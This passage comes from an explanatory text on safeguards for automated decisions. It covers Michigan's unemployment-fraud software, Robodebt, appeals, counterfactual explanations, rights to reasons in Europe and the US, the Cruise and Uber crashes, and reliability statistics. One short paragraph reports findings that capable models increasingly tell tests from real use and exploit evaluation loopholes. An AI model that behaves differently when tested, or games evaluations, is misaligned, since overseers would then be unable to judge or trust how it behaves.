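The reversals came too late to undo some of the damage. One woman near Detroit had declared bankruptcy, according to another article from Bridge Michigan. The state fought a separate lawsuit for compensation up to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that the plaintiffs could receive money. The state then agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). Michigan Public (2022) reported that a cut-off date excluded some people who had been wrongly accused. Just over 3,000 people shared the settlement after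 waiting nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Robodebt

Australia made almost the same mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the Robodebt scheme divided people's annual income from tax records into equal fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to owe thousands of dollars. The software followed fixed rules, as in Michigan. People who disputed a debt had to find payslips that were sometimes years old.

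Some of them appealed to a tribunal and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings at the next level, where the tribunal would have published its decision. The people who won no longer owed the money, but the government kept sending the same demands to others. A royal commission later examined how the scheme had continued despite the rulings.

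In 2019, after Madeleine Masterton sued with the help of a legal aid service, the Australian government reduced her debt to zero, so her case no longer forced it to defend its method of calculating debts from averaged income alone. But a second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained court orders. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was not valid and stopped relying on averaged income alone. In 2020 it announced refunds of about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts. Two later settlements of a group lawsuit added A$112 million and A$475 million in compensation.

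Masterton's case shows that an operator can use individual remedies to keep a faulty system running. Settling with the few people who challenge their decisions costs the operator little if one person's win doesn't change the outcome for anyone else.

### Correcting many cases at once

*Group correction* removes that advantage. When an appeal reveals a fault, the operator has to find everyone the fault affected and correct their decisions too. This can make a weak appeal system fairly strong. Suppose a fault affects 50 of the lender's applicants, each with the 7.2% chance of correction from the earlier example. The chance that at least one applicant has their decision corrected is 1 − 0.928⁵⁰, or about 98%, compared with about 53% if the fault affects only 10 people. If the lender traces the cause from one successful appeal, it can correct all 50 refusals.

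The calculation assumes that each person's chance is independent of the others'. If the fault also sends the refusal letters to the wrong addresses, all 50 people may fail to appeal. Someone also has to recognise that the successful appeal points to a wider problem, and a reviewer whose job is to close one file at a time may not do so.

Finding every case affected by the same error is harder with an opaque system. Michigan's agency could search for all cases with averaged wages because people had written the averaging rule. If a neural network makes errors for an unknown reason, nobody can list the cases it got wrong for that reason. The operator can still correct or retrain the model, run past refusals through the new version and automatically reopen those where the answer changes. This requires having kept the original data, and a person should check the reopened cases because the new model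 will also make mistakes.

Another remedy is to *reverse the burden of proof*, so that the operator has to show its decision was right. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove a debt with old payslips. In Michigan's later review, the agency overturned its decision in a case built on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some people who had committed fraud presumably kept their money as a result. The default rulings of Appeals Centre Europe also count missing evidence against the operator, but they achieve much less because platforms can ignore them.

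*Compensation* covers losses that a reversal does not undo, and it also gives the operator more reason to prevent errors. An agency that wrongly takes money loses little if it only has to return it, but more if it also has to pay for the bankruptcy that followed.

Finally, operators can *publish their reversal rates*. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, treats each decision that a platform reverses on the original evidence as an admitted error. On that basis, the number of reversals is a minimum for the number of errors, regardless of who chose to appeal.

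In one example, a platform removes a million posts and aims to be wrong about no more than 3% of them, or 30,000. If it later reverses 47,000 removals, it has missed the target, unless more than about 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill. Reversing only 20,000 would not show that it had met the target, because nobody knows how many wrongful removals went unappealed.

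Published rates can also give operators a bad incentive. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a platform can reduce its reversals by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrongful removals. A reversal rate is therefore more informative when published with the number of decisions, the share appealed and the results of a random check of decisions that nobody appealed. American insurers do not even have to publish the number of appeals. KFF notes that an insurer that reports approving 0% on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none.

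### False and strategic appeals

Easier appeals also attract more people whom the system rightly refused. Suppose the lender rightly refuses 29,000 applicants in addition to the 1,000 it wrongly refuses. If 5% of the 29,000 appeal, their 1,450 appeals far outnumber the 90 from wronged applicants. If reviewers mistakenly grant a tenth of those 1,450, they approve 145 bad loans while correcting 72 wrongful refusals. Reviewing all 1,540 appeals at an hour each would take one employee most of a year.

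The lender would report that it reversed 14% of refusals on appeal. That figure does not show that wrongly refused applicants had an 80% success rate, or that two-thirds of the reversals were mistakes. Whether the system is worth having depends on how the harm of a wrongful refusal compares with the cost of a bad loan.

Some people appeal even when they expect to lose, because an appeal can suspend the decision. This lets a debtor put off paying or a fraudster keep an advertisement online. Operators can limit this by suspending only decisions that can safely wait. Collecting a disputed debt usually can wait, but a suspected scam should stay offline until someone has checked it.

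The Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly submit plainly unfounded complaints. According to Maynard's figures, platforms did so about 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025, and YouTube made 1.52 million of those suspensions. The total is not a reliable measure of abuse, because the platform that made the original decision also judges whether the complaint was unfounded. YouTube reversed its decision in response to only 9.6% of complaints, and if it rejected too many valid ones, some of the people it suspended may have been right.

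A fee also discourages weak appeals, and Hungary's dispute body charges a small one. But even a small fee can deter someone with a strong case who has just lost her benefits. Refunding it to successful appellants helps only those who can pay first. The lender could instead have staff spend a few minutes on each appeal and give a full hearing to those that identify a factual error or add evidence. It would also need to give a full hearing to a random sample of the others, to find out how many good appeals the sorting rejects.

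## Challenging a decision without knowing its reasons

An appeal is more likely to succeed if it points to a mistake than if it only asks again, but someone who does not know why she was refused cannot tell which fact to dispute. A woman in Vienna, known in court as CK, had this problem when a mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. According to the EU's Court of Justice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". She could not tell from this answer whether her address had caused the refusal, or whether the agency had recorded it correctly.

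### Does a challenge need reasons?

The argument that it does runs roughly as follows:

1. To contest a decision is to claim that something in it was wrong, such as a false fact or an irrelevant factor.
2. Nobody can make that claim without knowing which facts and factors produced the decision.
3. A person without the reasons can therefore repeat her request, but she cannot contest the decision.

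The usual argument is that people can challenge a decision without knowing its reasons if the appeal leads to a completely new decision. For example, a student who doubts an exam mark can ask a second examiner to mark the script from scratch, and the second examiner does not need to know what the first one was thinking.

Whether knowing the reasons for a decision would help someone challenge it depends on how the operator handles the challenge. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out four possibilities under the GDPR. A human reviewer could decide the case without the model, decide it after considering the model's output and the applicant's objections, or check the input data and have the model decide again. The model could also run again without human involvement. If the reviewer ignores the model, the reasons for the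 first decision make no practical difference to the second. In the other three cases, knowing them could help, because the original error may still be in the data or the model.

A new decision also needs a standard that the reviewer can apply, like the examiner's marking scheme. The burden of proof also matters. An applicant who must show that the refusal was wrong is back to guessing what it was based on. If the lender must instead show that she fails its published conditions, she can respond to the case it makes. She then gets the reviewer's reasons for the new decision, even when nobody can state the model's reasons for the original one.

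### A signature, an income and a prediction

Suppose the Danish agency's network rejects a founding document that the founders did sign. A case worker can see the signature and register the company without knowing what misled the network, so the reply succeeds here. But the company still needs to know that the agency thinks a signature is missing, or it will waste time checking the rest of the document.

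Review is less likely to correct a wrong income record, as when the lender's software recorded a month's pay as a year's. A reviewer with the same file would reasonably refuse the applicant again, so a new decision helps only if the reviewer asks for fresh evidence or the lender has to prove the income it relied on.

Otherwise the applicant has to find the error herself. The GDPR lets her obtain a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected. But Wachter and colleagues pointed out that the right to correction does not oblige a company to identify the records that most influenced a decision, so she might have to check tens of thousands of items. If she knew that income was decisive, she could check just that item.

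When a decision rests on a prediction, there may be no mistaken record to find. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants with a certain score would default and 70 would repay, and the lender refuses them all. An applicant may be one of the 70, but no document can prove it. A loan officer who reconsiders the case will only make another prediction, and the experiments on human review give little reason to trust it more than the first. Putting the burden of proof on the lender also achieves less, because the lender can produce default figures that are accurate for the group but don't show whether this applicant would repay.

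Reasons would be more useful to this applicant. If she learned that the model had marked her down for an eight-month gap in employment, she could explain that she had been nursing a parent and had worked steadily since. If she didn't know about the mark-down, a sympathetic reviewer could still invite her to add anything relevant, but she would have to guess what to mention. She might lose even if she knew the reasons, because she would have to persuade someone that the gap means less in her case than in others.

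The claim that people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it is therefore weak for facts that a reviewer can recheck and fairly strong for predictions. Unfortunately, predictions are a large part of what lenders and courts want models for.

### Counterfactual advice

To help people respond to decisions made by opaque models, Wachter and colleagues proposed giving them *counterfactual advice*, a statement of which changes in their circumstances would have produced a different output. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells him that it would have approved the loan if his income had been £45,000. The bank can find this out by changing the income in his application and running the model again, without examining how the model works.

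Advice about what would have changed a decision can expose a wrong record immediately. If a rejected applicant earns £36,000 and reads that an income of £32,000 would have been enough, she knows the lender has the wrong figure.

Wachter and colleagues mostly looked for the smallest change that would alter the result, though they recognised that some changes are more use to a person than others. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, made it a strict condition that the person could actually carry out the change. They put the problem in this form:

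minimise cost(a)
subject to f(x + a) = approve, with a in A(x)

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *a* is a set of changes to it, and *f* is the model. A(x) contains only the changes feasible for this person, so it might allow a higher income but not a lower age. The cost measures how hard a change is. One of the paper's measures uses an applicant's rank in the population, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

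Take a lender with a very simple model:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands of pounds − 2 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 12. An applicant with an income of £24,000 and two missed payments scores 12 − 4 = 8, so she is four points short. Several changes would close the gap:

| Change | New score | Can she make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £32,000 | 16 − 4 = 12 | Perhaps |
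| No missed payments | 12 − 0 = 12 | No, because the payments are in the past |
| Income of £28,000 and one missed payment | 14 − 2 = 12 | Perhaps, if old missed payments drop off her record |

The easiest change for her to make depends on her circumstances. If her pay could rise by £4,000 and one missed payment was about to expire, the third row would suit her better than the first.

The second row is useless as advice, and the method of Ustun and colleagues would leave it out. But it could be the most valuable row in the table if the missed payments belong to someone else with a similar name. Lyons and colleagues relay the criticism that advice on how to change assumes the decision was correct, whereas someone refused because of faulty data needs to appeal. A refusal letter that supports both advice and appeals would list the unchangeable facts that mattered as well as the changes worth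 attempting.

### Where the advice fails

Advice goes out of date when the model changes. Suppose the applicant takes a year to reach £32,000, and meanwhile the lender raises its pass mark from 12 to 13, so she now needs £34,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an operator could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a certain time. The lender would then bear the risk of a recession during that time, so it would probably keep the period short. A six-month promise would be little use to this applicant, who needs a year.

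Her own efforts can also make the calculation wrong. If a more complicated model also counts time with the current employer, changing jobs for higher pay could lose her as many points as the pay rise gains. Ustun and colleagues suggest telling people which other factors must stay the same, or recommending a slightly larger change than the model requires.

Some changes raise the score without making anyone more likely to repay. Ustun and colleagues generated lists of changes from German credit data, and several of the options included having a telephone. Another list, for a 28-year-old in a different dataset, included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. An applicant who follows such advice may get a loan she cannot repay. If many people follow it, the factor stops predicting default and the lender will have to change the model, which makes everyone else's advice out of date.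 The lender could recommend only changes that are likely to improve repayment, but it would need to know what causes people to repay, and a model trained to predict does not provide that information.

Other people have no feasible way to gain approval. An applicant with ten missed payments and an income of £24,000, for example, would need to earn £64,000 to pass the simple model. A model can also make approval impossible, whatever a person changes. Ustun and colleagues trained several versions of a credit model on data from 30,000 people. Some versions left part of the group with no way to gain approval, because one factor recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted. Other versions made almost as few errors and gave everyone a way to gain approval. A lender could also fix the problem by counting only recent defaults.

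The choice of training data can also make approval harder to reach. In another test, when the researchers left everyone under 35 out of the training data, the typical young adult whom the model refused had to move at least 66 percentile points on some factor to gain approval, compared with 14 when the data included young people. An individual refusal letter would not show this, but a lender can find it by running the calculation for everyone it refuses.

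These findings come from linear models, which add up weighted factors as the example does. For such a model, software can prove that no feasible change exists, and the proof took less than a tenth of a second in the researchers' tests. With a neural network, a search may find a change that works, but a failed search does not prove that none exists. An applicant therefore has reason to be wary if the operator of an opaque system tells her that nothing she could do would help.

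Any of several changes would also have reversed most refusals, and the operator chooses which ones to report. In the tests of Claude Sonnet 4 described earlier, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed some loan decisions. A lender using that model could truthfully tell some applicants that they would have been approved with a different religion, but it would rather tell them to reduce their debts. Ustun and colleagues imagine a person with 16 ways to reverse a refusal, 15 of them legally contestable, and suggest that the model may then be open to challenge. If the lender disclosed only the sixteenth, nobody would notice the other 15, so a regulator needs access to the full list.

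Language models complicate this further because they can give the same application different answers on different runs. A lender would have to run the altered application many times before it could honestly tell someone that £32,000 would have been enough.

### What the advice discloses

Operators worry that counterfactual advice will reveal their models, and with a simple model it does. The applicant in the example learns that she would pass with an income of £32,000 and two missed payments, or with £24,000 and none. If she guesses that the model is linear, she can work out that each missed payment raises the income she needs by £4,000. These two pieces of advice then give her the lender's entire rule, which is to approve anyone who earns at least £24,000 plus £4,000 for every missed payment.

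Each letter would reveal much less about a network with hundreds of factors, though applicants could pool what they learn. Ustun and colleagues mention a German campaign to reconstruct SCHUFA's credit score from information sent in by the public. Wachter and colleagues think the danger is small if operators limit how many counterfactuals they provide. But a tighter limit also makes it easier for operators to leave out counterfactuals that would embarrass them.

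Researchers disagree about whether the advice is an explanation. Wachter and colleagues treat it as one because it identifies facts on which the decision depended. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) gives this view some support by arguing that models that sort people into categories are less suited to questions about causes alone than to questions such as why someone was rated high risk *rather than* low risk. Ustun and colleagues hold that the changes that would reverse a prediction do not reflect the principal reasons for it.

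The advice answers one of the three questions that Doshi-Velez and colleagues wanted an explanation to answer, namely whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. It is a partial explanation because it leaves out how the model combined income with everything else and does not justify using income at all. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. A model with the same quirk could produce accurate advice about dates of birth, but its refusals would still be indefensible. Wachter and colleagues also accept that counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to test a system for racial bias.

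### Rights to reasons in Europe

CK's dispute produced the leading European ruling on what a company has to tell people. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The company refused, citing trade secrets, and lost in court in 2019. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, then decided that the company had already disclosed enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the judgment. CK sued again, and the second court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert concluded that she needed, among other things, the data used, the mathematical formula, and the value the company had assigned to her for each factor. The company would also have to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers,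 so that she could check the result.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person is entitled to an explanation of how a decision about her was made. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is effectively counterfactual advice. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

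This goes further than Wachter and colleagues expected in 2017, when they read the same provision as requiring only a general overview of the system. Operators of opaque systems can list the data they used and test how changes affect the output, but they may be unable to describe how the model combined the data. The press release mentions no exemption for complexity. It is unsettled whether counterfactual advice alone would satisfy the ruling.

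The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it may not cover a lender whose staff actually decide each case. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), is broader in this respect because it covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if they significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A loan officer could probably describe both without knowing why the model produced its score. Organisations can therefore meet the duty even when they use opaque systems, but the applicant may learn very little about the score.

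Article 86 may not help anyone refused a loan in 2026. Under the Act's amended timetable, *Entry into Force and Application*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and this seems to include Article 86. But the article depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which do not apply to lending or hiring until December 2027. On the most natural reading, Article 86 has no practical effect in those areas until then. The European Union's 2026 amendments also contain an exemption for older systems that refers to the whole Act, so some applicants may never be able to use Article 86 against a private lender.

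The GDPR's right of access, on which CK relied, remains in force while the EU negotiates the wider changes to the GDPR mentioned earlier.

Some national laws go further, such as a French law of 2016 that gives people a right to information about government decisions made with an algorithm, even if the algorithm only assisted an official (Edwards and Veale, 2018, *Enslaving the Algorithm*). On request, the authority must disclose the data it used and where they came from, how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, and, where appropriate, the weight of each factor in that person's case. The law does not cover private lenders.

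Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information looks like a remedy but changes nothing. Few ordinary people request their data, and even a model's weights may not show that it is biased. CK was unusually persistent in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month. More than five years passed between her victory in 2019 and the 2025 ruling, and the case then had to return to the Austrian court.

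### American credit notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific, principal reasons. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) explains that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but need not describe how each one affected the result. The regulation's official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Congress wanted the notices to help people correct errors and improve their credit, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions.

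The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the regulation, said in 2022 that a lender cannot excuse missing reasons on the grounds that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. It added that reasons taken from a second, approximate model may not be accurate enough. A lender with an opaque model therefore risks breaking the law if it cannot find the true principal reasons, and *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* reports that the rules may lead lenders to favour more interpretable models. The bureau's statement is less secure than the Act itself, since under the previous administration the bureau had stressed the rules' flexibility towards AI.

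A notice of this kind can differ from counterfactual advice even when both are accurate. One method in the official commentary names the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average. Suppose the average applicant to the simple lender earns £28,000 and has missed half a payment. The woman in the example scores two points below the average applicant on income and three points below on missed payments, so the notice would put missed payments first. Counterfactual advice would tell her to earn £32,000. The notice is more useful to her if the missed payments were recorded by mistake; otherwise the advice is. Ustun and colleagues propose including a list of changes in the notice, so that people would have both.

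## Failures that nobody listed in advance

Output bounds, human review and appeals all depend on predictions. Someone has to foresee which outputs would do damage in order to write a bound, and which cases need a person's attention in order to arrange a review. Anyone who sets up an appeal system is predicting who will notice harm. For example, a refused applicant who receives a list of reasons can correct a wrongly recorded payment only if she spots the mistake.

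A safeguard can work as designed and still miss a failure that its designers did not predict. The shop's £200 limit stops large refunds but not wrongful refusals. The lender's staff review only low-confidence decisions, so they never see the high-confidence refusals that the payroll fault produced. Michigan's agency allowed appeals, but many of the people it accused did not learn of the accusation in time to appeal.

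### Forbidden and permitted lists

Operators can write a bound as a *forbidden list*, which names the outputs that software must block, or as a *permitted list*, which names the only outputs that may take effect. The choice matters most when a model produces something nobody thought of, because a forbidden list lets that output through and a permitted list blocks it.

For example, the shop might forbid its agent to change prices or delete orders. A supplier then updates the shop's software and adds a tool for merging customer accounts. The agent can use the tool immediately because merging accounts isn't on the list of forbidden actions. If the shop had instead listed the actions it permits, the agent could not use the tool until someone at the shop allowed it.

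Lists of permitted actions also block harmless and useful actions that nobody thought to include. As a compromise for robots, Google suggests limiting how far their actions can depart from the default settings without the user's explicit consent. The user then has to judge an unfamiliar action, perhaps with little idea of its possible consequences.

People can write a list of permitted actions without first listing possible failures, but they must judge that each action is acceptable in every situation where the system might take it. Twenty actions in a thousand kinds of situation make 20,000 combinations, and people tend to think of an action only in the situations where it normally occurs. A crash in San Francisco shows what can happen when a system takes a permitted action in a different situation.

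### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cruise, the taxi could not have avoided hitting her, but the dragging was a separate failure in its response to the collision.

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, Cruise said the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over often makes sense, because a car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor scrape may cause a second crash.

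Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes the findings of Exponent, a firm that reviewed the technical causes. The software mistook a frontal impact for a side collision, so the car pulled over. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side the whole time, but the software only briefly detected her legs and did not classify or track her. It also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb, and so had little reason to move.

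A list of permitted actions would not have helped, because the software already had one with only two items. Pulling over was one of them, and Cruise had included it as a safety fallback for when something went wrong. The designers had to predict when a car could safely move after a collision, and their rule failed for a person lying on the ground.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. A narrow repair would add this situation to the cases in which the car must stay still. A broader repair would reverse the default, so that the car stays still unless it has confirmed that the space beneath and around it is clear. The broader rule would also protect a trapped cyclist or dog without anyone having to list those cases. However, some cars would block a lane after a trivial bump, and might hold up an ambulance.

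### Looking for failures before release

Engineers usually begin with a *hazard analysis*. They break the system into functions and ask what would happen if each one did too much, too little, the wrong thing, or the right thing too late. They then trace the consequences and assign a safeguard to each serious one. For the shop's refunds, they would quickly find overpayment, missed payment and payment to the wrong person. But they can ask these questions only about the functions and situations they have thought to include.

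ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles that came out in 2022, deals with failures in which nothing has broken but the design cannot cope with the situation. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | They change the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive | They search for these scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests |
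| Not hazardous | They confirm that the vehicle copes | No action is possible or needed |

The aim is to identify unknown hazardous scenarios and then make them safe. The standard requires developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, which is a claim about how often failures happen. They do not have to prove that they have found every hazardous scenario.

Some people at a company may know about a hazard that its software does not account for, as happened in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, mentioned earlier.

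### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructs how the software interpreted what its sensors detected:

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
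|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Instead, it predicted her path from what objects of the assigned type usually do, which for vehicles and bicycles is to follow their lane. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from observed movement and only if the pedestrian classification stayed the same, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

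The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of that second, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. So the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

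Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible interference between the radars. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or reduced the impact.

Uber could have foreseen this hazard, and its trainers did. Its cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators to deal with such pedestrians and relied on them as the safeguard, while its software could not assign these pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, but this one was looking at her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

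A longer list of hazards would not have been enough, because someone also had to check that the safeguard for each hazard would work. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere and would keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. The second change probably covers more cases, since it helps the software track anything that moves into the car's path, including things it cannot identify.

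### Adversarial tests and incident reports

Adversarial testing can find cases that a hazard analysis missed, as the Danish tester did with a picture of a toy animal. Google also describes automated versions, in which one neural network generates inputs meant to fool another. An automated search can try far more inputs than a person can, but someone first has to specify what counts as a failure. For example, a search for inputs that make a loan model approve bankrupt applicants will not reveal whether the model treats a religious minority differently.

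Testing has become less reliable for the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even many passed tests give little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody imagined, because they describe real events. However, they usually come after the harm and include only what someone noticed and chose to report. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian, but did not mention the dragging. A list of failures compiled from that account would have included a collision that the car did not cause and omitted the failure of the fallback.

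### Why nobody can show that a list is complete

A list of failures is complete only if it includes every failure that could occur in any situation the system could meet. Tests cover only some of those situations, so they cannot rule out an unlisted failure in a situation that nobody tried.

With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes close this gap by reading the rules. If a program refuses every applicant with more than three missed payments, they know what it will do with someone who has missed 19, even if they have never tested that case. With an opaque system, they have no rule to read. They also can't safely assume that it treats similar cases similarly, because the Danish network accepted a toy as a signed document, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed some loan decisions after one added sentence about religion.

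A complete list of possible failures is achievable in small, closed settings. A model that receives only two yes-or-no answers has four possible inputs, and staff can test all four. Engineers can also prove that some controllers never break a stated rule. But they cannot prove that they have stated every rule that matters, because that depends on what people would consider harmful in situations that have not yet arisen.

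Adding "anything else" to the end of a list of possible failures makes the list logically complete. This is sometimes useful because it reminds the operator to prepare a general response, such as shutting the system down. But it doesn't help anyone write a bound or choose cases for review, because it doesn't indicate what to look for.

The lender's list may still be complete, but the lender cannot confirm this. It can, however, estimate how often failures happen and how many are of new types.

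### What a clean record supports

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but if it were above 1 in 1,000, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials.

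Even if the lender runs 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100 failures in 100,000 decisions a year. One failure among the 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on that rate to about 1 in 630.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If deaths did occur at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

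Uber's 50,000 trips look much less impressive by this standard. If each was a full 11.2-mile loop, the cars had covered about 560,000 miles. Even with no deaths and no changes to the software, that distance would only have supported an upper limit of about 540 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 500 times the human rate.

The problem gets worse as the required failure rate falls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. This is a typical standard for life-critical systems such as aircraft controls. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

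Developers may not be able to avoid the wait by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

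By their calculations, testing is more practical for systems that make decisions slowly and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the waiting time falls to about 16 months. A loan model fits this description, since a computer can process millions of invented applications overnight. But a trial counts only if someone can tell whether the answer was right. Nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid, so the lender can quickly test for crashes, impossible values and inconsistent treatment, but not for wrong predictions.

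### How many failures are of a new kind

A clean record limits how often a system fails. Once an operator has recorded some failures, it can also estimate how likely the next one is to be of a type it has never seen. The method comes from the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If *N* is the number of recorded failures and *f₁* is the number whose type appears only once, then

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ f₁/N

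If 40 of 1,000 recorded failures are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next failure will be of an unrecorded type is about 4%. A failure picked at random from the record has exactly a 4% chance of being of a type that the other 999 don't include, and the next failure can be compared with the full record in much the same way.

The estimate is the probability that the next failure will be of a new type. If the lender's system fails in 1 of every 1,000 decisions and 4% of those failures are of new types, the lender should expect about four unfamiliar failures in 100,000 decisions. The estimate doesn't measure how serious those four will be. If no type of failure appears exactly once in the record, the estimate is zero, but the list may still be incomplete because a rare type may not have occurred yet.

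The result also depends on how staff sort the failures. The system will seem to have few new types of failure left to find if they file every wrong income under "data error", and many if they treat each payroll company's fault as a separate type. The record also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, and unfamiliar ones may be the easiest to overlook.

### When conditions change

Both estimates apply only if future cases resemble past ones. Suppose the lender ran its 3,000 clean trials on salaried employees and then begins lending to self-employed people, who soon make up 2% of its applicants. The trials contain no evidence about the self-employed applicants. If the model gets every one of these applicants wrong, the failure rate will be 2%, twenty times the limit the trials seemed to support. Every failure might also be of a new type, whatever the old record suggested.

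The trials must be independent as well as representative. If the lender makes its 3,000 trials by taking 30 applications and changing small details in each, it may learn little more than it would from 30 independent trials. The upper limit would then be about 10%, not 0.1%.

Changing the model has a similar effect. After retraining, the old record describes a system that no longer exists, so the count should strictly restart from zero. Operators can carry over some confidence if the change was small, but with an opaque system it is hard to know how much a small change in training has altered. People who search for weaknesses also make past trials unrepresentative, because a fraudster will choose the one application in a million that the model mishandles.

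Butler and Finelli add that if the chance of failure varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period of interest, which requires even more testing.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

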